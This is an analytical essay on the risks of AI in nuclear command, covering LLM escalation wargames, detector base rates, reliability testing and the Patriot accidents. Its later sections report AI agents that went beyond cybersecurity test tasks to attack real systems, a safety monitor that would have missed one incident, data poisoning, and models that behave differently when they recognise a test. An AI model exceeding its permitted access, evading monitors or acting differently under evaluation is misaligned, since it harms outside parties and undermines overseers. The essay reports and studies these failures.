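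Testing the model on past crises doesn't solve the problem, because its training data probably includes how they ended. Developers could instead test it on frequent events, such as whether Chinese aircraft will intercept an American patrol next week. Accurate forecasts of these events would be evidence that the model can predict China's routine military behaviour, and might support some confidence in its forecasts of conventional responses. They would be much weaker evidence for its forecasts in the two nuclear rows, which matter most to the decision.

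Supporters of the proposal can fairly reply that human advisers have the same problem. A general who says that China "probably won't" use nuclear weapons is also guessing, and is harder to hold to account because "probably" could mean many things. With a number, people can at least see that they disagree. But 68 per cent looks like a measurement, and an officer used to weather forecasts might trust it as much as those forecasts, which have been checked thousands of times.

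The meaning of the number also depends on how the software produces it. A language model could output a percentage directly, or analysts could use the model to run a simulated crisis 100 times and count the outcomes. If 68 runs ended in conventional attacks, that would measure how often the model produced such attacks under those instructions, not how often Chinese leaders would order them. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame that examined whether AI can usefully simulate an adversary, partly because human experts who play that role are expensive and hard to find in large numbers.

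### Crisis games between models

The early evidence came from models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of the same model in charge of one invented country each. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

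They scored each action by its severity:

score = 2ˣ − 4

Here x ranges from 1 (de-escalation, scored −2) to 6 (nuclear escalation, scored 60). In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7 per cent. The models often escalated suddenly and without a pattern the researchers could predict.

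Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used much newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them more severe than the model intended.

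At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on its opponent's homeland. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear actions to that level. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

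In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of the games. Payne suggests that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

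The games also give some evidence about Peters' proposal, because the models had to forecast each other's moves. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out war. But in one game, on the eleventh of twelve turns, Claude was close to winning and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic attack and won. Claude's low average error did not keep it from misjudging the most important turn, when its opponent's behaviour changed.

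The game's rules explain part of the escalation. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, so cautious players tended to lose, and the scoring didn't penalize the winner for civilian deaths or for the reactions of voters and allies. Payne found that nuclear superiority was useless to a model unwilling to use its weapons, but the scoring rule alone would produce a similar result. It doesn't explain why three models behaved so differently under the same rules, or why none of them offered even a small concession.

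### Asking for advice instead

A model that plays the ruthless premier of an imaginary country may be following the character description, so its choices may differ from the advice it would give a real government. Two experiments from August 2026 come closer to decision support because models had to say what a state should do.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, gave each version to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model had to choose whether to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

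Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its crisis answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The average rate for threats and use combined was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since real nuclear doctrines differ.

The models often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five runs gave the same advice for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who saw only one answer would not know that another run might have given a different one. Staff could run each question many times and report the spread, but agreement between runs would not make the advice safe. Gemini was the most consistent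 model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models as advisers to the only nuclear-armed side in a board game. A launch guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. When the adviser's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a further test with the same strategic situation and English prompts, an instruction to reason in English led to launch recommendations in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 37 per cent for an instruction to reason in Japanese.

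GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power | Every game |
| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear power in a board game | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

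The rows measure different things. For example, one of Payne's games gave a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, while the other two experiments recorded single decisions. Even so, the table makes it hard to say that GPT-5.2 has a general tendency to use or avoid nuclear weapons. The 95 per cent figure reported in headlines reflected the particular game as much as the models that played it.

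All these results depend on the prompts. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) adds another example, a simulated dispute over Greenland in which a framing around coercion raised the rate of escalation across eight models from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. Staff in a real crisis would also have to write a prompt. They would probably mention a deadline if there was one, and describe the threat in alarming terms if they were alarmed. If those choices can change the advice, this sensitivity to the prompt is a serious fault in an adviser as well as a weakness in the experiments.

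Developers replace models quickly, and these results may not apply to the next version, which may be more restrained or merely different. A nuclear command would have to repeat the tests with every update, using its own instructions and documents, even if the previous version had done well.

People escalate in wargames too. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon game that included senior officials, limited nuclear strikes grew into a general nuclear war. A fair comparison needs people and models in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared human experts with older models in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models also became more or less aggressive depending on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or simply asked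 for the team's actions. None of the three 2026 experiments had a human comparison group, so they cannot show that a model would give worse advice than a general.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of their training text. Classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and far less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. If Panda and Reddie are right, a model built to imitate Chinese leaders could reproduce what those leaders want Americans to believe.

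Panda and Reddie would rather use language models to write scenarios, analyse transcripts of games and help human players think through an opponent's possible responses. Part of the Heritage proposal could still work this way. A model could list ten ways that China might respond to an attack on Hainan, without estimating how likely each one is, and planners could check the list for any they had overlooked. They could reject a bad suggestion after a few minutes' discussion, and a good one would be useful even if nobody knew its probability.

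## Why AI's benefits and failures carry over together

A language model can give a fluent answer to almost any question. This makes it useful for paperwork, but it also means the model will give confident but changeable advice about nuclear war. Such connections matter to the template argument, whose second premise is that what makes AI good at a task does not depend on the domain, and whose fourth is that AI's failures carry over as well. If one property of the software causes both a benefit and a failure, a nuclear force can't gain the benefit without at least risking the failure.

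The gap between civilian and military uses of AI is unusually small, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). A targeting model may share most of its faults with the civilian model that engineers adapted to make it, whereas a tank shares few with a family car.

### Learning from examples

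Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average error on a set of examples as small as possible:

average error = (error on example 1 + … + error on example n) ÷ n

Training picks up any pattern that lowers the model's average error on the training examples, including patterns that no analyst has noticed. But that average doesn't include cases outside the examples. If a model learns to tell vehicles apart partly by the trees around them, that helps in a forest but is useless in a desert. Simmons-Edler and colleagues illustrate this problem, called distribution shift, with a targeting model that learns in forests and misidentifies desert vehicles. The average error on a test can hide the problem. A model that errs on 2 per cent of forest photographs and 30 per cent of desert ones has an average error of only 3.4 per cent if 19 in 20 test photographs show forest.

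Language models have a similar weakness with text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple questions, including well-known puzzles with a crucial detail changed. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

McDonnell and colleagues describe a nuclear version of this mistake. A decision-support program trained mainly on peacetime data might treat a massive cyberattack as grounds for a nuclear response. But in a war that had already killed thousands, an enemy who switched from missiles to cyberattacks might be trying to de-escalate, and the program could miss this.

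Learning from examples also makes a model vulnerable to attack. An enemy who can alter the training data can influence what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. An enemy can also manipulate the inputs the model receives in use. Poisoned data could make a weapon miss or a warning program report an attack that isn't happening, so both halves of the always/never rule are at risk. Attackers can hack fixed-rule programs too, but those have no training data to poison. Defences exist, but SIPRI reports that making a model harder to fool often makes it worse at detecting new kinds of threat.

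### One model for almost any task

AI is no longer as narrow as McDonnell and colleagues found it in 2023, so a nuclear staff could use one language model for many jobs instead of a separate product for each. Because the model can do so many jobs, officers will also use it for some that nobody has tested it on. Engineers can test a launcher detector on photographs of launchers, but they can't list every request an officer might type into a language model.

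The brittleness has declined but not disappeared. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, sixteen answers in total, the average for those five fell to 86 per cent.

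If mistakes were scattered at random, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get all sixteen answers right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure was higher, so mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and asking again would not have exposed those errors. Mistakes were also hard to predict. When one of the better models failed somewhere in a set, it usually failed on just one version and answered the other three correctly every time. An officer who had seen a model count the vehicles in one photograph correctly would have little reason to expect a mistake in the next.

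The researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the questions are not a fair sample of ordinary work. People working alone without tools got 91 per cent of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try. But people and models find different things hard. Visual errors accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. Counting objects was among the hardest tasks for models but among the easiest for people, so a supervisor who checks only what people find difficult will miss mistakes that models tend to make.

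Anyone can give a general model a request in ordinary language, so some people will phrase their requests badly. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a planner who asks for the greatest possible chance of destroying one target. The software finds a plan that achieves this, but the explosions throw up dust and fallout that cause other nuclear missions nearby to fail. They also imagine a leader who asks whether an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". If the software treats anything above 50 per cent as likely, it could answer yes at 51 per cent, and the leader might take that to mean an attack is almost certain.

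### The same model in every command post

Each new imagery analyst needs years of training, but engineers can copy a trained model in minutes. McDonnell and colleagues see this as a benefit for the small staffs who would run nuclear operations from aircraft if an attack destroyed their headquarters. With AI support, a few people could do work that normally needs many.

A copy of an AI model has the same flaws as the original. Ordinary software already causes widespread failures this way. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A backup command post is meant to keep working when the main one fails, but if both use the same model, data that causes an error at one will probably cause the same error at the other, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

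Buying models from different companies would help less than one might expect, because those models can fail on the same questions. One of Kelly and colleagues' sets had four versions of a question about spatial relationships, and 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that version and 11 on the other three combined. They came from three competing companies, but those companies use similar methods and probably much of the same training data.

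### Speed and the Patriot accidents

At the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American spy plane photographed Soviet forces in Cuba at least 36 hours before senior officials heard about it. Software that shortened such a delay would give leaders more time to think. The same speed would leave people less time to intervene if the software acted on its own conclusions.

The Patriot air-defence system both succeeded and failed during the 2003 Iraq war. In automatic mode, its software could classify a target and fire unless the crew stopped it, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to work through every step. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and stopped at least eight, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an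 American F-18, killing three airmen.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes the second accident. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, to allow a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired without a further order. The interceptor's seeker found the F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

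Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that much automation reasonable for Safeguard, since commanders in a nuclear war would accept very high risks. The Army transferred the method to Patriot without considering how the new setting differed. Patriot operated in a lower and far busier part of the sky, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that any aircraft over Iraq was almost by definition American or British.

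AI transferred back into nuclear command would also give leaders more time to decide while leaving less time to correct mistakes. Crews would need roughly 5 to 15 minutes to carry out a launch order. If software cut that time from 15 minutes to 5, a president would have ten more minutes to decide, but anyone who later discovered that the order was a mistake would have ten fewer minutes to stop it. Connecting fast programs to one another makes this problem worse. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a program that passes launch authority to the highest surviving official, linked to another that sends out launch orders automatically. If the first malfunctioned, the second could spread an unauthorised order before anyone had time to stop it.

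Competition can also use up the time AI saves. If the United States, Russia and China all act faster, each has less time to respond to the others. A leader who believes an enemy could disarm their country within minutes might order a nuclear response after hearing of an attack on a single base.

### Agents that go beyond the task

An agent is useful because it keeps working without supervision and tries another route when the first one fails. In 2026 that persistence led several agents to go beyond their tests and enter real organisations' computers. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents involving its Claude models. In each, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access. A set-up mistake had given it access, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. The models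 worked alone for 10 to 34 hours at a time and broke into systems outside the exercise.

One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped once it concluded that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

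Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they were doing. The models did harm by pursuing the task too single-mindedly. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the problem also occurred at OpenAI, which had just disclosed that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

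Nuclear forces hold exercises constantly, often on equipment much like what they use in real operations. In 1979 a training tape briefly looked like an attack. An AI agent could make the reverse mistake and treat a real network as part of an exercise. Suppose an agent defending American NC3 followed an intruder back into Russian military computers, thinking they were part of an exercise. Its instructions might have been purely defensive, but Russian officers could reasonably suspect an attempt to disable their own nuclear command. American officials would then have to explain the error during a crisis, when Russia would have little reason to believe them.

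### Failures that engineers can't explain

Nobody can write rules for recognising every half-hidden missile launcher. A trained model can recognise such launchers because what it has learned is in its parameters instead of in written rules, but for the same reason engineers can't look up why it reached a decision. SIPRI describes a trade-off in which models have become less interpretable as their performance has improved, and techniques that make a model easier to explain have so far reduced its performance to some extent.

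Even a developer can struggle to explain what its model did. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, an explanation based on what the models had written as they worked. By September, its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents, questioned the models and studied their internal activity, and they withdrew that explanation as too strong. They also searched the training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

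After the false missile warnings of 1980, engineers traced the fault to a computer chip and could replace it. If a model with billions of parameters produced a false warning, engineers might find no faulty part to replace. Commanders would then have to either switch off a system they depended on or keep using it without knowing what would set off the next false warning.

Opacity can also mislead a rival. Intelligence agencies can count another country's missiles, but they can't easily judge how good its software is. McDonnell and colleagues warn that leaders might wrongly believe their own AI has given them a nuclear advantage, and act on that belief.

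### When the software is usually right

McDonnell and colleagues list nine ways in which AI's technical weaknesses and its effects on people could increase nuclear risk. Most come from the properties described above:

| Source of risk | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Failure of a single AI system | Any of the properties |
| Interactions between AI systems | Speed |
| Unsuitable training data | Learning from examples |
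| A tool that doesn't suit its task | Generality |
| Attacks by an adversary | Learning from examples, copying |
| Unskilled use | Generality |
| Less time for decisions | Speed |
| Too much or too little trust | The software is usually right |
| Loss of human skills | The software is usually right |

The list has no separate entry for agents that exceed their task, which is understandable because the research dates mostly from 2021 and 2022. It includes two problems that would exist even with simple, slow software.

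Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, grows as the machine improves. If a program gives a crew 100 alerts a year and one in 1,000 is wrong, an officer who serves for three years has a 74 per cent chance of never seeing a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰). Checking would come to seem pointless, and when a mistake did appear, the officer would have had no practice at catching one.

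Patriot's crews were in a similar position, although their software followed fixed rules. Investigators found that crews trusted the system unquestioningly. This trust had grown after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and over the same period the Army reduced crews' training and experience. After the accidents, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to do this reliably. He also rejects the common belief that automation reduces the need for training, because people must understand a complex system before they can overrule it.

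Too much trust was only part of the explanation. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and bad data links left some batteries almost isolated. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and Patriot had problems with all three. Crews trusted their displays, they had few chances to influence the automatic mode, and the Army had shortened their training. Telling crews to be more careful would have addressed only their trust in the displays.

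Nuclear warning crews have had the opposite experience, because every alarm of a large attack has so far been false. That makes a new alarm easier to doubt, as it was for Petrov in 1983. An AI filter could change this, because officers who hear that the software has already removed the false alarms will have more reason to believe any alarm that remains. Skills can also fade higher up the chain of command. A staff that has relied on software to generate options might struggle to think of others, and a leader might then choose a nuclear strike because nobody had suggested anything better.

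### Could engineers remove the failures first?

One objection is that nuclear forces adopt AI last, so other users may discover its failures and developers may fix them before any nuclear command buys the product. Recent progress supports this. When models had to be right every time, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 per cent on Kelly and colleagues' test and its successor scored 74 per cent. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Some experts also expect nuclear forces to keep their rule-based software, in which case many of the newer failures would never reach them.

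But 30 per cent is far too high for an agent on a nuclear network, and Anthropic is unsure how well its simulation predicts real-world behaviour. Its testing before release did not anticipate the incidents because it had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Developers mostly fix the failures that their customers encounter. A bank will never find out how a model behaves when warning satellites stop transmitting during a war, so a failure in that situation could still be present when a nuclear force adopts the model.

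Organisations can also ignore failures they already know about. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. The Army then improved its procedures, but similar errors occurred in later tests, particularly when crews faced situations they had not trained for. Organisations that keep rule-based software avoid the failures of machine learning, but they also give up its benefits.

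The objection is correct that failures can become rarer while the benefits remain, so the two need not carry over in the same proportion. But the benefits are harder to transfer. Accurate recognition depends on plentiful, representative data and on someone noticing mistakes. Nuclear work often lacks both, whereas failures can occur without them. This makes the fourth premise stronger than the second. AI's useful properties carry over into nuclear work, but they produce the same benefits only where conditions are similar enough.

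### Remedies in common

If failures share causes, research into those causes can help everyone who uses the software. McDonnell and colleagues therefore place their nuclear recommendations within wider military and civilian work. Anthropic, for example, found that extra alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Any later military user of such a model would benefit, even though the work had no military purpose.

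Nuclear forces can also use what conventional forces have learned about the people who operate automated systems. After the Patriot accidents of 2003, the Army added oversight of the system's firing decisions, gave trainees similar cases and taught them to question how the system had classified a target. Nuclear warning crews could train in the same way, using software designed to be wrong occasionally.

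For nuclear systems, the Federation of American Scientists memo starts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's civilian framework for managing AI risks. The memo would add tests on data from the nuclear task, simulated attacks on the software and its operators, and trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Nuclear organisations would have to run these tests themselves, because civilian developers don't have the secret data or the crews.

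## How far success elsewhere predicts success in nuclear use

The third premise of the template argument is that success elsewhere is evidence of success in nuclear use. A good record supports a claim only to the extent that the record would have been less likely if the claim were false. Suppose an investment firm has used a model for five years to count cars in satellite photographs, and the counts have been accurate. A model easily fooled by decoys could have the same record, because nobody puts decoys in a supermarket car park. The record is therefore strong evidence that the model can count vehicles in the open, but almost no evidence of how it would perform in a war.

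### What the nuclear setting changes

Data on nuclear crises is scarce, and according to SIPRI, few of the recorded cases reflect today's rivalries among several nuclear powers. Governments also keep their red lines vague on purpose, so a model trained on official statements learns from text written to leave readers uncertain. Developers could add secret data, but few people are allowed to see it, so few could check what the model had learned from it.

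A bank can keep improving its filters against fraudsters who adapt, because customers soon report their losses. But a state that found a way to fool a rival's warning system would have good reason to keep the method secret until a war. Failure rates from random tests are also a poor guide to how a model will perform against such an opponent, because even if the model fails on only one input in a million, an opponent who knows that input can make it fail at any time.

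Commercial developers can release a product that is right 97 per cent of the time, collect complaints and repair the faults, so its later success partly reflects those repairs. Nuclear forces can learn this way from mistakes with spare parts, but they cannot take back a nuclear strike ordered because of a false warning. Airlines learn about rare accidents from reports of near misses, but nuclear forces usually keep theirs secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists incident reporting between government, AI developers and weapons laboratories among its policy options.

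### The same detector in two jobs

The target's rarity can matter as much as the detector's accuracy. A detector might catch 99 per cent of targets and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of everything else. If an analyst gives it 10,000 satellite photographs, of which 1,000 show a military vehicle, it will find 990 of the vehicles and wrongly flag 9 of the other 9,000 photographs. About 99 per cent of its alarms will be right, so the analyst would soon learn to trust it.

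Now suppose that a warning centre uses an equally good detector. Its sensors record 10,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches, missile tests, fires and sunlight on clouds, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a real attack, counted here as a single event. The detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless events, which makes ten false alarms a year. It gives an average of 0.00099 real alarms a year (0.001 × 0.99), so:

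share of alarms that are real = 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 10) ≈ 1 in 10,000

The detector is as accurate as before, but the base rate has changed from one vehicle for every nine empty photographs to one attack for every ten million harmless events. An alarm multiplies the odds that the target is real by 990, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate (0.99 ÷ 0.001). That raises odds of 1 to 9 to 110 to 1, but it raises odds of 1 to 10 million only to about 1 to 10,000, so almost every alarm would be false. Patriot crews faced a milder version of this problem in 2003, when there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

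The chance of an attack isn't the same every week. In a severe crisis, leaders might put it at one in ten for the coming week. About 190 harmless events would then produce 0.19 false alarms on average, compared with 0.099 real ones, so about one alarm in three would be real. But that result depends on the chance of an attack, which no sensor measures. Leaders who overestimated it would also trust the alarm too much. A crisis would probably also bring more harmless events, and so more false alarms, as both sides moved forces and held exercises.

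### Second detectors that share mistakes

If a second detector's errors are unrelated to the first one's, and the centre counts only events that both detectors flag, false alarms fall from ten a year to one a century, and about 9 per cent of the alarms are real. Requiring a third such detector to agree would raise that share to 99 per cent. The centre would also miss more attacks, about 2 per cent with two detectors and 3 per cent with three.

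Most of this gain disappears if the detectors make even a few of the same mistakes:

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10 | 0.01% |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 0.01 | 9% |
| Two, where the second repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | 0.1 | 1% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of them | 5 | 0.02% |

Two detectors can easily share mistakes if developers trained them on the same data or adapted them from the same base model. Both could then misclassify an unusual reflection that was missing from the training photographs. Buying them from different suppliers doesn't rule this out, since models from competing companies sometimes fail on the same question.

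Officers would also find it hard to discover the problem through use. The second and third rows of the table differ by a factor of nine in how far a commander should trust an alarm. But in the third row, the detectors would share a false alarm only about once in ten years, so officers could serve whole careers without seeing enough cases to tell the two arrangements apart. It is safer to choose detectors with clear reasons to fail differently. For example, agreement between a trained model using satellite data and an old rule-based program using radar data would usually be better evidence than agreement between two trained models.

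### Three million trials

Testers often want to know what a run of successes proves. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that testers can't reject with 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a run one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so:

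p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a run of 300 trials without a failure shows that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1 per cent. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. The trials also have to resemble the cases the system will meet in use, and a million runs on the same photograph count as one trial.

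In the imaginary warning centre, 3,000 harmless events pass in less than four months, so testers could soon show that a good detector's false-alarm rate was below 0.1 per cent. Showing that it was below one in a million would take 300 years. The rate of missed attacks is even harder to measure, because testers would need about 300 attacks without a miss to show that a detector catches 99 per cent of them, and there have been no attacks. Testers can use space launches and missile tests to check that it detects rockets, but these usually involve only a few rockets at a time, and nobody is trying to hide them.

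Warhead designers must keep the chance of a premature detonation to no more than one in a billion. Testing that directly would take about three billion trials, so they can combine simple barriers instead. If three barriers each fail less than once in 1,000 times, and for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together less than once in a billion times. About 3,000 tests of each barrier, 9,000 in all, could support that figure. The method works because engineers can examine the barriers and explain why heat or a stray current that defeats one should not defeat the next. Nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts that fail independently in this way.

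Commercial AI developers have the advantage of very large numbers of trials. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious as the four it already knew about. But testers also have to notice the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an earlier search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident.

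### How Strategic Command measures reliability

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has long had to estimate the reliability of weapons it can rarely fire. *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes the requirements of the command's 2020 testing instruction, which the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained through a freedom of information request.

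The instruction defines a weapon system's reliability as the probability that the warhead will detonate at its intended point, leaving aside enemy action. The armed services test a new weapon enough times to estimate this probability with a set precision. Each year after that, they run enough tests to detect a drop of a given size from the previous year. Over the long term, the test weapons should be a random sample of the deployed force. The services also record the cause of each failure and which results they excluded, in enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation, and few commercial AI products come with such a record.

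The services estimate the probability that a crew will receive a valid order and carry it out in time. Flight tests begin with an exercise order where feasible. Twice a year, missile crews also simulate a launch, turning the keys but stopping just short of firing. The radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos is satisfactory at 99 per cent connectivity over a year and unacceptable below 96 per cent.

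Those percentages are far from one in a million. Nuclear forces accept imperfect individual links and meet the "always" requirement partly through backups, whereas the "never" requirement for a warhead is one in a billion. Demanding three million trials of every AI tool would therefore be unreasonable. A program that chose a radio channel, with the old equipment ready as a backup, might need only a few hundred realistic trials, but one that could cause a false attack warning would need far more.

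Hayes criticises the command for leaving the reliability of crews and their orders out of its estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target. If a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85 per cent of the time, the combined reliability is 76.5 per cent. The services may also choose different methods of calculating crew reliability, and the command removed many of the required test sizes and confidence levels before releasing the document. Outsiders therefore can't judge how demanding the tests are.

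The instruction has no measures designed for AI, though the command may have added some since 2020. Hayes suggests measuring detection errors, resistance to manipulated inputs and the timing of exchanges between people and software. He also suggests accounting for faults that could affect several parts of the force at once.

Even a long record from existing equipment is limited evidence of how it would perform in a nuclear war. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. He added, "I really can't effectively explain that to you," because engineers had built the system some 50 years earlier along many different paths. By the rule of three, about 820 days without a break put the daily chance of losing contact in peacetime below about one in 270, with 95% confidence. Ashton Carter, a physicist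 who later became defence secretary, argued in 1987 that no single probability could describe communications during a nuclear attack, because connections would come and go as explosions destroyed stations and disturbed the atmosphere.

Hayes suspects that precise figures could give a president false confidence and encourage the use of nuclear weapons. That is possible, but the instruction doesn't show which figures a president would see.

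### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike a missile, may behave differently when it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often recognise a test, guess what it is for and occasionally change their behaviour. Such changes may also become harder to catch in real use. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

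Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was meant to measure had a large effect. Correct and incorrect information about the test's purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

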